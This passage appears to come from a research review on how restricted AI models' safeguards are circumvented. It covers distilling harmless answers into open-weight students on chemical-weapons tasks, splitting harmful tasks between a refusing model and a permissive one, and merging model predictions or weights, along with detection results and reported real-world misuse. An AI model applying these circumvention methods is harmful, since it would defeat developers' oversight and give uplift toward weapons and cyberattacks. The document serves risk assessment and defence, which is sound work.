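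The self-trained control is more convincing than the textbook control because it keeps the format and subject roughly the same and changes only who wrote the answers. The extra gain must therefore come from something in Claude's text. The textbooks differ from Claude's answers in more ways, since they are continuous prose and mostly explain basic principles. The textbook control shows only that these textbooks were a poor substitute for Claude's answers, and an attacker could look for better public sources.

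The study's margins of error understate the real uncertainty. They reflect how much the fine-tuned model's answers vary when it repeats the same tasks, but not how much the result might change with another training run or a different set of eight tasks. They also treat the weak and strong models' scores as exact.

### Did the students learn new facts?

The earlier distillation studies left open whether a student can learn facts from a teacher or only better ways of using what it already knows. To investigate this, Kaunismaa and colleagues checked 40 of Llama's answers per task, before and after training, for a correct sequence of reactions.

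On one task the share rose from 0% to 11%. On another it fell from 23% to 0%, and on two more it barely changed. The researchers call the rise concerning because it suggests that harmless data can teach a model a harmful fact. But the rise is only about four answers in 40, which could easily be chance. The drop, from about nine answers to none, is harder to explain by chance. So this test is stronger evidence that fine-tuning made the model forget something than that fine-tuning taught it something new.

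The tasks that depended most on knowing a synthesis improved least. But when the researchers supplied the missing sequence in the question, the fine-tuned model generally used it as well as the original model or better. Llama therefore probably learned mostly how to work out and write up a procedure from Claude. That skill would still be useful to an attacker, who might get the facts elsewhere.

### How close the harmless subject has to be

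In another experiment, the researchers changed the subject of the training data but kept the same teacher (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), student (Llama 3.3 70B) and weapons tasks.

| Subject of the training answers | Share of the gap recovered (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Organic chemistry, synthesis | 33.7% ± 3.6 |
| Organic chemistry, no synthesis | 28.6% ± 4.9 |
| Biology | 16.9% ± 4.1 |
| Inorganic chemistry | 11.2% ± 3.5 |
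| Inorganic chemistry, synthesis | 7.4% ± 3.4 |

Transfer fell quickly outside organic chemistry. The gap between organic synthesis and either inorganic set is several times its standard error. The differences within organic chemistry and biology's lead over general inorganic chemistry are too small to be sure of.

This is the study's best evidence that the students learned more than Claude's style. The answers in all these subjects have a similar length and format, so if style were enough, answers about inorganic synthesis should have helped about as much as answers about organic synthesis. They recovered less than a quarter as much. By contrast, the students in Gudibande and colleagues' 2023 study had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style.

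The transfer is also narrower than in s1, where training on mostly mathematical reasoning raised a student model's score on graduate-level science questions. This may be because the s1 traces showed a model thinking at length, which is useful in almost any field, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers were finished procedures in a particular field. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

The narrowness helps developers somewhat because, as Kaunismaa and colleagues point out, a defence would have to restrict only the harmless abilities closest to the dangerous one. However, organic synthesis is a large part of ordinary chemistry, and a company that withheld it from everyone would lose students and drug researchers as users. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest vetting customers who want advanced scientific help. Monitoring customers' questions would be less effective, because the developer sees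 only innocent ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about distillation in general, noting that every collection method it lists also has benign uses.

### Stronger teachers and more answers

The most worrying result is that within both Anthropic's and OpenAI's model families, every later release was a better teacher. The researchers gave each model the same set of harmless compounds and trained Llama 3.3 70B on its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers closed 38.8% of the gap, Claude 3.6 Sonnet's 47.2%, and Claude 4 Opus's 71.1%.

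The last figure means that the student closed 71.1% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not to Claude 4 Opus. The researchers measured every student against the older Sonnet model so that the results would be comparable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Llama starts at 2.0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 4.0, and the student reaches 3.4 after training on Opus's answers. The student has then closed 70% of the gap to Sonnet. If Opus would score 5.0, the student has closed only 47% of the gap to its teacher.

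The fixed reference is the right choice for measuring how capable the student became, since a higher percentage always means a higher score. It doesn't measure how much of the new teacher's ability the student failed to gain. Results also varied widely between tasks. On one task the student reached about 180%, far beyond Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the average includes all eight tasks, the student averaged about 56% on the other seven.

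The steady rise may not hold when the teachers come from different developers. In the OpenThoughts experiments, which compared such teachers, QwQ-32B taught better than the stronger R1. Answers from different developers' models may differ in ways unrelated to ability. Successive models from one company probably write more alike, so quality may matter more in comparisons between them.

Llama's weights stayed the same throughout, but the danger they could pose after cheap fine-tuning grew each time another company released a better model. The results of pre-release tests can therefore go out of date even if the model doesn't change, and the developer cannot recall the weights. Kaunismaa and colleagues recommend that open-weight developers test for this kind of uplift before release and account for future teacher models.

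More data also helped. Three tasks kept improving up to the maximum of 10,000 examples, while some others stopped improving at 500. In slides for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Kaunismaa and colleagues reported that a significant gain needs only about 1,000 examples. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the data-size experiment is the only one in which they didn't control for answer length. Some of the apparent gain could come from students learning to write longer answers.

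Even so, the amounts are tiny compared with those used in commercial distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new measures have cut the data distillers collect from Claude by around 90% to 99%. That could be a severe loss for a company trying to copy a model's general abilities, but limits on volume are a much weaker defence when the goal is one narrow ability. If a campaign had been collecting a million answers, a 99% cut would leave 10,000, twice as many as the main experiment used.

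### What safeguards still prevent

Kaunismaa and colleagues also trained Llama on harmful answers about chemical weapons from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to see how much being limited to harmless text hinders an attacker. They removed every example that mentioned a chemical that appears in the test tasks. The harmful data closed 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for harmless answers about organic synthesis.

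Safeguards that blocked all the harmful answers and none of the harmless ones would therefore reduce this kind of transfer by about a third. The researchers conclude that safeguards give some protection, but that using a better teacher more than offsets it. Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus transferred more capability, at 71.1%, than harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two sets of questions differed, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable, but with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher for both, the choice of question set changed the result by only about five points. The effect also persisted when the training outputs came from a system guarded by additional filters.

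But "a third" understates the effect of the safeguards. Someone who could get harmful answers out of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have little reason to train a student on them, because they could use Claude directly, which scores 100% on this scale. Safeguards that force an attacker to train on harmless answers instead remove more than 60% of that advantage, and the attacker also has to do the training. Comparing 50.9% with 33.7% shows only how much of the transfer through training depends on the data being harmful. Most of it doesn't, which is a problem for any safety case that considers only the restricted model's own outputs.

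In an appendix on policy, Kaunismaa and colleagues argue that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind dealt with attacks on a model's interface and theft of its weights, but did not explicitly cover this risk.

### How far the result reaches

The study graded written instructions in one field. No one tried to follow them, and the only human participants were the experts who checked the grading, so it isn't an uplift study. A person would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and a half-point improvement in a document may or may not help with any of those.

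A student that closed the whole gap might still be unable to write reliable instructions. In the check with ordinary chemicals, the strong model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 2.6 and the published procedures scored 4.6, so the strong model itself fell well short of expert work. PGR is a relative measure, so it does not show whether either model has crossed a capability threshold. Kaunismaa and colleagues write that their students do not match frontier models, but that if a frontier model is far beyond a threshold, a student that recovers part of its lead could cross the threshold too.

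The models are also old by now. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the restricted frontier, so an attacker today would start with a much better student than Llama 3.3 and could use a much better teacher. It is hard to predict whether the share of the gap recovered would be larger or smaller. A stronger student may have less to gain from the teacher's answers, or it may learn more from them. The method was also basic, with a single round of supervised fine-tuning, so a determined group could have recovered more than 38.8% even with the same models.

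No outside group seems to have published a replication, and an exact one would be difficult because the researchers withheld the specific tasks and the rubrics. Withholding them was sensible, but it leaves the field relying on one team's measurements. The Singapore report says that assessments of open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning are uncommon, and that it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

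### Biology and cybersecurity

Kaunismaa and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to biology, because biology may depend more on knowledge than chemistry does. If fine-tuning mostly improves how a model uses facts it already has, then removing those facts beforehand could weaken the effect.

Some evidence supports this. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers removed dual-use material (information with both peaceful and harmful applications) from the original training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model. Restoring the lost performance took up to 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, about 30 times as much text as Kaunismaa and colleagues used. The two experiments differ in subject, model and scoring, so the ratio is only suggestive. The original training data of the student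 models in the chemistry study probably included plenty of relevant material. A useful next experiment would be to train a filtered model on a strong teacher's harmless answers and test whether the dangerous ability returns.

Harmless and harmful skills are even closer together in cybersecurity, since finding a flaw in a program is the same work for a defender and an attacker. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an internal study of whether a teacher model's outputs on such work pass on cyber ability to a student model. One version of the student trained on the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that customers normally see. Another version, built from the same pretrained model, trained on the teacher's exact reasoning traces. The teacher's work was in programming and defensive cybersecurity, according to a Spanish news report,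 OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

After supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests than the student trained only on summaries. Both students were then trained further, using what Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies as reinforcement learning. After that, OKDIARIO reports, the student trained on traces led only with the largest amount of computing power tested, and the student trained on summaries did better with less.

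OpenAI takes the results as a sign that hiding a model's reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack abilities, but the results support this only in part, because the advantage mostly disappeared after further training. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep its models' reasoning private. More importantly, the comparison measures what exact traces add to the outputs that customers already receive. Measuring how much cyber ability those ordinary outputs pass on would require comparing the student with itself before training and with a student trained on its own answers, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did in chemistry.

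## Splitting a task between a restricted model and a permissive one

An attacker can also use a restricted model's harmless answers without training anything on them, by splitting a task between that model and a permissive one. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this with language models and image generators in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced working programs with a deliberate security flaw in 43% of attempts, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. Kaunismaa and colleagues, who trained a model on a restricted model's harmless answers, call this the work closest to their own.

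The method works because the hard part of a harmful task is often harmless. Most of a program with a deliberate flaw is ordinary code, which takes skill to write but which any model will help with. Adding the flaw takes less skill, but a restricted model refuses to do it. Claude could write the code but refused the task, and Llama 2 usually failed to write a working program. A developer who tested either model alone could reasonably have judged it safe in this respect.

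### The threat model

Jones and colleagues describe an attacker who has a set of models $\mathcal{M}$ and wants an output with some harmful property. A test $r$ returns 1 for an output that has the property and 0 for any other. At turn $n$, the attacker's strategy $a$ chooses a model $m_n$ and a prompt $x_n$, and the model returns an output $o_n$:

$$a(\mathcal{M}, \tau, r) = (x_n, m_n), \qquad o_n = m_n(x_n)$$

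Here $\tau$ is the record of all earlier turns, including each turn's model, prompt and answer. The attacker wins if $r(o_n) = 1$ and loses after $N$ turns without a win. If $\mathcal{M}$ contains only one model, this is the ordinary case that developers already test.

The definition doesn't require any model to break its rules. A restricted model can refuse every harmful request and still complete most of the task, as long as another model produces the final output. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model could enable misuse, and that developers should keep testing a released model in combination with new models as they appear.

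Jones and colleagues also require the attacker to be bounded, meaning unable to produce the harmful output alone. Without this condition, an expert who had already written a harmful program could "misuse" any model by having it copy the text. The model would have contributed nothing, so comparing one model with two would be pointless. They say the condition holds when the attacker wants to automate the misuse and must settle on one strategy in advance, or when the models are better at the task than any human.

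The experiments mostly cover automated use. The same procedure ran on every task, and nobody corrected bad answers. This setup allows a fair comparison between models, but it measures how much one model helps another, not how much the pair would help a person. A skilled attacker might get more from the pair by adapting to each answer, or might not need it at all.

### Insecure code and the one-model baseline

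For the main experiment, Claude 3 Opus wrote 100 programming questions and three possible security flaws for each, making 300 tasks. An attempt counted as a success if GPT-4 judged that the program worked and contained the flaw. Jones and colleagues paired three restricted models, Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, with five open-weight ones. The open-weight models still had their original refusal training, but most nearly always complied.

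| Open-weight model | Alone, in one step | Alone, with the task split | With Claude 3 Opus | Gain over its better score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 points |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% | 25.4 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 points |

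Claude 3 Opus scored 0% by itself, whether or not the researchers split the task, because it nearly always refused.

Nearly all of the gain from splitting the task came from Claude's code. Llama 2 70B reached only 3.3% when it did both halves itself, compared with 43% when Claude wrote the code. This control is important because models often do better on small steps than on one large one, so splitting might have helped even without a second model.

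Splitting the task without Claude's help lowered Mistral's score by 7 points and Mixtral's by 9, so an attacker with only one of these models would do better not to split. The right baseline therefore depends on the question. Claude's contribution once the task was split is the difference between Mixtral's 31.3% with Claude's help and its 16.3% without it. The attacker's overall gain is smaller, because Mixtral could reach 25.3% alone by not splitting the task.

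The gains varied widely by that second measure. Mistral's score doubled, while Mixtral's rose by 6 points, which could be chance given standard errors of about 2.6 points on each score. The two models had almost equal scores at the start, so their ability to do the whole task alone does not explain the difference. A permissive model also has to be good at working with code it did not write, and Mistral may have been better at this.

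The choice of Claude model for the hard part mattered less. Llama 2 70B scored 39.0% with Haiku, the smallest of the three, and 42.7% with Opus. Four of the five open models did best with Opus, and Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that the risk grows as restricted models improve. However, most of the differences are small compared with the margins of error. Withholding only the developer's strongest model would have prevented little of the misuse on these tasks.

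### Images and automated splitting

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to produce realistic nude images of people in 300 described scenes. The restricted model was OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and the permissive one was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight model that often produced unrealistic images or ignored parts of the description. The researchers labelled the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced each one.

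The pair succeeded 30% of the time on scenes in unrealistic settings, against 2% for Stable Diffusion alone. On scenes of people doing yoga on a beach, the pair succeeded 54% of the time. Stable Diffusion alone scored 0% on the yoga scenes when it worked in one step and 12% when it did both halves of a split task, so splitting explains some of the pair's gain on those scenes, but not most of it.

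In both experiments, a person worked out in advance how to divide the task. Some tasks have no obvious division, so Jones and colleagues also tested automated splitting. The permissive model generated harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the restricted model solved them, and the permissive model used the solutions as examples when it attempted the original task.

They tried this on 130 requests for hacking scripts. Mixtral alone succeeded on 14, on 11 when it did every step of the split task itself, and on 28 with help from Claude 3 Opus. Mistral 7B went from 3 to at most 8. These gains are much smaller than the best ones for insecure code. Examples from a related task are probably less useful than a finished program that needs one change, and the permissive model still has to write the harmful script.

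The one-model baseline gave a different result for Claude 3 Haiku, which sometimes complied with these requests. Haiku succeeded on 5 tasks when asked directly, on 14 when it did every step of the split task itself, and on 17 with Opus's help. Most of the improvement came from splitting the tasks, but without the baseline, all of it would have appeared to come from combining the models.

In a last experiment, on political manipulation, Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus together used a person's past tweets to write posts meant to lower that person's opinion of a politician. The pair's advantage was 5% when the posts had one target and 33% when they had to work on two people at once, which suggests that help from a stronger model matters more on harder tasks. But GPT-4 simulated the targets, and the tweets came from accounts in a Russian disinformation operation, so the result is weak evidence of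 whether the posts would sway real people.

### How far to trust the numbers

GPT-4's grading is the main weakness of the code experiments. Judging whether a program would work gives weaker evidence than running it, and a language model may give higher scores to code that looks professional. Claude's code probably looked more professional than Llama's, which could have inflated the pair's scores. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that expert graders would have been better but say that paying them to label 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. Some of the researchers struggled to check the code without a model's help.

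Even so, grading errors are unlikely to explain a rise from 3% to 43%, and gains were similarly large in the image experiment, which used human graders. Grading errors could much more easily explain smaller differences, such as Mixtral's 6 points.

The questions could also have favoured the pair. Jones and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to write them because it produced much harder problems than the other models they tried. These questions may suit Claude's abilities better than an attacker's real tasks would, which would exaggerate Claude's contribution. Real tasks may also be harder to divide between the two models.

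The models date from 2022 to 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that later models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o do not refuse Jones and colleagues' example tasks. An attacker could now get such tasks done with a direct request, so the tasks no longer test what splitting adds.

Jones and colleagues made only limited attempts to jailbreak the restricted models. They concede that a better jailbreak might have beaten the combination of models on some tasks, but argue that splitting a task would still work with a restricted model that nobody could jailbreak.

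### What happens as permissive models improve

A better permissive model can do more with a restricted model's help, but it also needs that help less. The results for insecure code may show both effects. Llama 2 70B gained four times as much from Opus as Llama 2 7B did, while Mistral and Mixtral, which could already do about a quarter of the tasks alone, gained less than Llama 2 70B. An attacker cares about the total share of tasks completed with help, which was highest for Mistral, but the gain matters more to a developer judging the marginal risk of a release.

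Brown and colleagues measured this gain with newer models. They define misuse uplift on a set of tasks $T$ as

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks an attacker completes with the restricted model's help and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share the permissive model completes alone. Unlike performance gap recovered, this doesn't require a score for the restricted model working without safeguards.

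Uplift can appear only on tasks that the permissive model fails and the restricted model refuses. Brown and colleagues therefore generated thousands of multiple-choice questions about biological misuse and kept those that several strong models agreed on, that Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused, and that two weaker models usually got wrong. This left 50 questions, about 1% of the total.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on these four-option questions. It scored between 28% and 33% when it did every step of a split task itself. With GPT-5's help it reached 45%, or 51% with an improved version of the method, although GPT-5 answered only 1% correctly when asked directly. The best of the four jailbreaks that Brown and colleagues tried on GPT-5 reached 19%. On models that refused less, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, jailbreaks did at least as well as splitting.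 Splitting therefore seems most useful against the best-guarded models, which supports Jones and colleagues' reply about jailbreaks.

Brown and colleagues then replaced the small model with much stronger open-weight ones:

| Open-weight model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |
| Kimi K2 | about 50% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
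| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |

The largest gains, those for Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K2, are misleading because some of the "uplift" comes from getting past the open models' own refusals. Both models scored low alone partly because they refused to answer questions, and an attacker could remove those refusals with cheap fine-tuning.

On these questions, GPT-5's contribution shrank as the permissive model improved. It added roughly 20 points to the 7B Qwen model, 10 to the 72B Qwen model, and nothing to Qwen3-235B, with a margin of error of 6 points. Gemini 2.5 still added 12 points to Qwen3-235B, perhaps because it refused less often than GPT-5, which answered only about half of the harmless-looking parts in the tests with the 7B model.

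Splitting a task may still help attackers even as open models improve. Brown and colleagues chose questions that were too hard for two fairly weak models, so a strong permissive model had little left to gain from splitting. An attacker with a better permissive model may attempt harder tasks, where the gap to the restricted model could still be large. A Qwen3 model also helped decide which answers counted as correct, which may have raised Qwen3-235B's score. And 50 multiple-choice questions don't represent a long project well, since an attacker might need the restricted model's planning or persistence more than its knowledge.

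Restricted models keep improving as well. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) reports that larger models can be more harmful than smaller ones from the same family under the same splitting procedure. How much a restricted model helps an attacker will therefore depend mostly on how far it is ahead of the best permissive model on the task. If open models catch up, the restricted model will help less, but only because the attacker can do the whole task without it.

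Brown and colleagues also found less uplift on 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because models refused fewer of them. An attacker has little reason to split a harmful question that the restricted model will answer directly. On an older set of biology questions that GPT-4.1 was willing to answer, the model even scored lower when the researchers split the questions than when they asked them directly.

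### Reports of attackers using several models

In a split task, a developer sees only the requests sent to its own model, which are the harmless ones. Brown and colleagues tested how well an automated filter, Llama Guard 3, detects such requests. They measured its AUC, the probability that it rates a random harmful request as more suspicious than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The filter scored 0.60 on parts of split tasks and 0.71 on jailbreaks. After training on examples of each, it scored 0.76 and 0.89. A larger model that was given a user's most suspicious requests together scored 0.86 on split tasks, but this method works only if the developer can link the requests to one user.

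Evidence about real attackers has the same limitation. Bengio and colleagues cite AI companies' own security analyses as the evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. The reports from 2025 and 2026 show that some attackers use more than one model, but none documents both halves of a task split between a restricted model and a permissive one, or measures what an attacker gained by combining models.

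OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the use of several models as a growing trend, but its examples are fairly weak evidence of task splitting. An influence operation, probably from Russia, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for phishing and malware and asked it about automating more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not confirm whether the group did so.

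A third case in the same report looks more like splitting. ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests, so the developer asked for pieces of code that each had legitimate uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't identify a second model, and the developer may have assembled the code by hand. OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT gave this person abilities they couldn't have got from public sources, but it has an interest in reaching that conclusion and didn't see the finished malware.

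OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the case closest to the threat model. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user also claimed that teams in their province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own computers, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

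People, rather than a permissive model, may have done the part that ChatGPT refused. The user's first request already contained a detailed plan, and the campaign broadly followed it. ChatGPT's known contribution was editing a report, which is not the difficult part of such a campaign. The posts that OpenAI found also attracted very little attention.

Chinese influence operators sometimes use American models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups that used ChatGPT to write and illustrate their posts. OpenAI says it doesn't know why they chose an American model.

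Amazon's security team could see more of what one attacker did because it found the attacker's files on an exposed server. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services in what AWS calls complementary roles. One wrote most of the tools and plans, and the other helped when the attacker got stuck inside a victim's network.

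This is good evidence that attackers combine models, but it doesn't fit the pattern Jones and colleagues studied. Both services were commercial, and AWS doesn't name them. In one case the attacker gave an AI service the layout of a victim's network, along with working passwords, and asked for a plan to break into more systems. That request was openly harmful, so the attacker was not using commercial models only for the harmless parts. AWS also attributes the break-ins to weak passwords and exposed login pages, and says the attacker mostly failed against better-defended targets.

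Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes a similar case. A French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties and media built a system of AI agents, some of which checked findings from different AI models. The activist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic doesn't name the other models or estimate what they added. Claude helped develop the method for breaking into websites, so here its safeguards failed on the harmful part of the task too.

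## Merging the predictions or weights of several models

Models that split a task exchange only text. Someone who can access the models' weights, or the probabilities they assign to each token, can also combine the models by doing arithmetic on those numbers. Researchers developed these methods mainly to avoid the cost of training large models. The tests described here cover ordinary abilities such as maths, coding and factual recall.

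### Adding a small model's fine-tuning to a large one

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. Pre-training on a huge collection of text produces a base model, which knows a great deal but often fails to answer the question it is asked. Fine-tuning then teaches it to follow instructions or to do a particular job. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, combined the two stages from models of different sizes. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, measures how fine-tuning changed a small model's predictions and applies the same change to a large base model, without altering any weights:

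$$\tilde{\pi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\pi^{\text{large}}_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;\frac{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{tuned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $y_t$ is a candidate for the next token. The first factor is the large base model's probability for this token. The fraction is above 1 if fine-tuning made the small model more likely to write the token, and below 1 if less likely. $Z$ is the sum of these products over the whole vocabulary, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

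Suppose a user asks where Marie Curie was born, and only three words are possible. The probabilities are invented.

| Next word | Small base | Small tuned | Ratio | Large base | Large base × ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1.9 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.57 | 1.9 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 1867 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The small tuned model's top answer is a place, as the user wanted, but it is the wrong city. The large base model ranks the right city, Warsaw, above other cities but puts a date first. The products add up to 0.82, and dividing each by 0.82 gives Warsaw a probability of 70%, although neither of those two models ranked it first.

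If all the models were the same size, the two base models would cancel out and leave exactly the tuned model. With different sizes, the formula is an approximation based on the assumption that fine-tuning would have changed the large model's predictions by the same ratios as the small model's. Mitchell and colleagues justify this by treating fine-tuning as reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The logarithm of the ratio then acts as a reward, and the formula applies the small model's reward to the large model.

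### Knowledge from the large model, manner from the small one

Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on three families of open-weight models, with small models of 7 billion parameters and large ones of up to 180 billion. They compared the combinations with a small model and a large model, each fine-tuned in the ordinary way. A large base model with small-scale fine-tuning recovered nearly 70% of the difference in factual accuracy between the two fine-tuned models, but less of the difference in helpfulness. The reverse combination, a small base model with large-scale fine-tuning, mainly improved helpfulness.

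GPT-4 graded the answers, which makes the exact figures uncertain. On 100 sample answers, it agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time about whether an answer contained a factual error. The researchers rechecked 30 of the disagreements and found that GPT-4 was right in 77% of them, so it was probably more accurate than the annotators but still unreliable.

The pattern is still plausible, because it matches Gudibande and colleagues' finding that training models to imitate ChatGPT passed on its style more than its knowledge. If the same holds for specialised skills, a small tuned model can guide how a large one approaches a task, but the large model must already have the facts.

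### How much of the gap proxy-tuning closed

In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) applied the same formula, which they called proxy-tuning, to a wider set of standard tests. They report that, averaged over five measures, it closed 88.1% of the gap between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and Meta's fine-tuned version, and 91.1% of the gap for the 13-billion-parameter model.

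These averages make the method look stronger than it is. The 70B base model could barely follow instructions, so almost any tuned model would have closed much of the gap. By the same calculation, the small 7B chat model alone closes about 76% of it. The table shows four of those five measures, along with tests that used small models tuned for code or trivia.

| Test (scores in %) | 70B base | Small tuned model alone | 70B base, proxy-tuned | 70B, directly tuned |
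|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (AlpacaFarm) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| School maths problems (GSM) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, open answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| Python functions (CodexEval) | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| Data science code (DS-1000) | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
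| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Proxy-tuning closed only 53% of the gap on maths. On code, it did only slightly better than the small specialist alone, or worse. It did better than direct fine-tuning on the open questions. Among the other tasks, it came closest to direct fine-tuning on trivia, where the large model's knowledge matters most.

*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) later applied the method to long reasoning. It used the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 1.5 billion parameters, to guide a 32B Qwen model that did not reason at length. The large model's average over six maths, science and coding tests rose from 35.0% to 42.5%. This closed 45% of the gap to a version of s1 and 30% of the gap to DeepSeek's 32B distilled model.

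An ability that DeepSeek had distilled into a very small model partly carried over to one 21 times larger, with no further training. But fine-tuning on reasoning traces can be cheap, as s1 showed, so anyone who has a model's weights would usually do better to train it directly. Combining predictions arithmetically makes more sense for models that are too large to fine-tune or whose weights are unavailable.

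Different vocabularies are no longer much of an obstacle to combining models' predictions. Zhang and colleagues matched each token to the one with the most similar spelling in the other vocabulary, and their Qwen guide then improved Llama, OLMo and EXAONE models on a maths test. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids the problem by converting every model's predictions into predictions of single bytes, the units in which computers store text.

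### Merging weights with task vectors

The same subtraction works on weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning on task $i$ and its weights before:

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda \sum_i \tau_i$$

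Here $\theta_{\text{base}}$ is the list of the base model's weights, $\theta_i$ is the same list after fine-tuning, and $\lambda$ scales the changes. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 after training on maths and 0.48 after training on code, the merged value with $\lambda = 1$ is 0.50 + 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.51. The merged model is the same size as the original and takes no more compute to run, whereas emulated fine-tuning needs three models running at once.

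In tests on image classifiers, adding two task vectors produced a single model that kept 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialists. With eight tasks, the best merged model kept 91.2%. *Reasoning Vectors* (2025) applies the idea to reasoning in language models. It subtracts the weights of a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning from those of a version also trained with reinforcement learning, then adds the difference to a compatible model. The reported gains were 4.9% on school maths, 4.3% on coding and 12.3% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

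Adding models' weights position by position requires a shared architecture, because otherwise the weights don't line up. A shared base model matters too, because two models trained from different starting points may store the same skill in different places, and merging the models would then combine weights with unrelated functions. Ilharco and colleagues tested only models with a common starting point, but other researchers have developed ways to align models that lack one.

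Merging is popular because it takes little compute. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes it as an efficient alternative to retraining or to running several models together. But the gains are small when the merged models are simply whichever ones are available. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested six methods for merging up to 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four base models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only simple addition of task vectors gave reliable gains. With all 12 versions merged, it beat the base model by an average of 1.0 point over 16 benchmarks. Two of the more elaborate methods made the models worse.

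The merged model also beat the best single fine-tuned version in three of the four families, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The two largest margins, both in Qwen families, are a little misleading because even the best fine-tuned version in each family scored below the base model. In the fourth family, no merge surpassed one unusually strong fine-tuned Llama model. These scores were averages over general benchmarks, so a large gain in one narrow skill is still possible.

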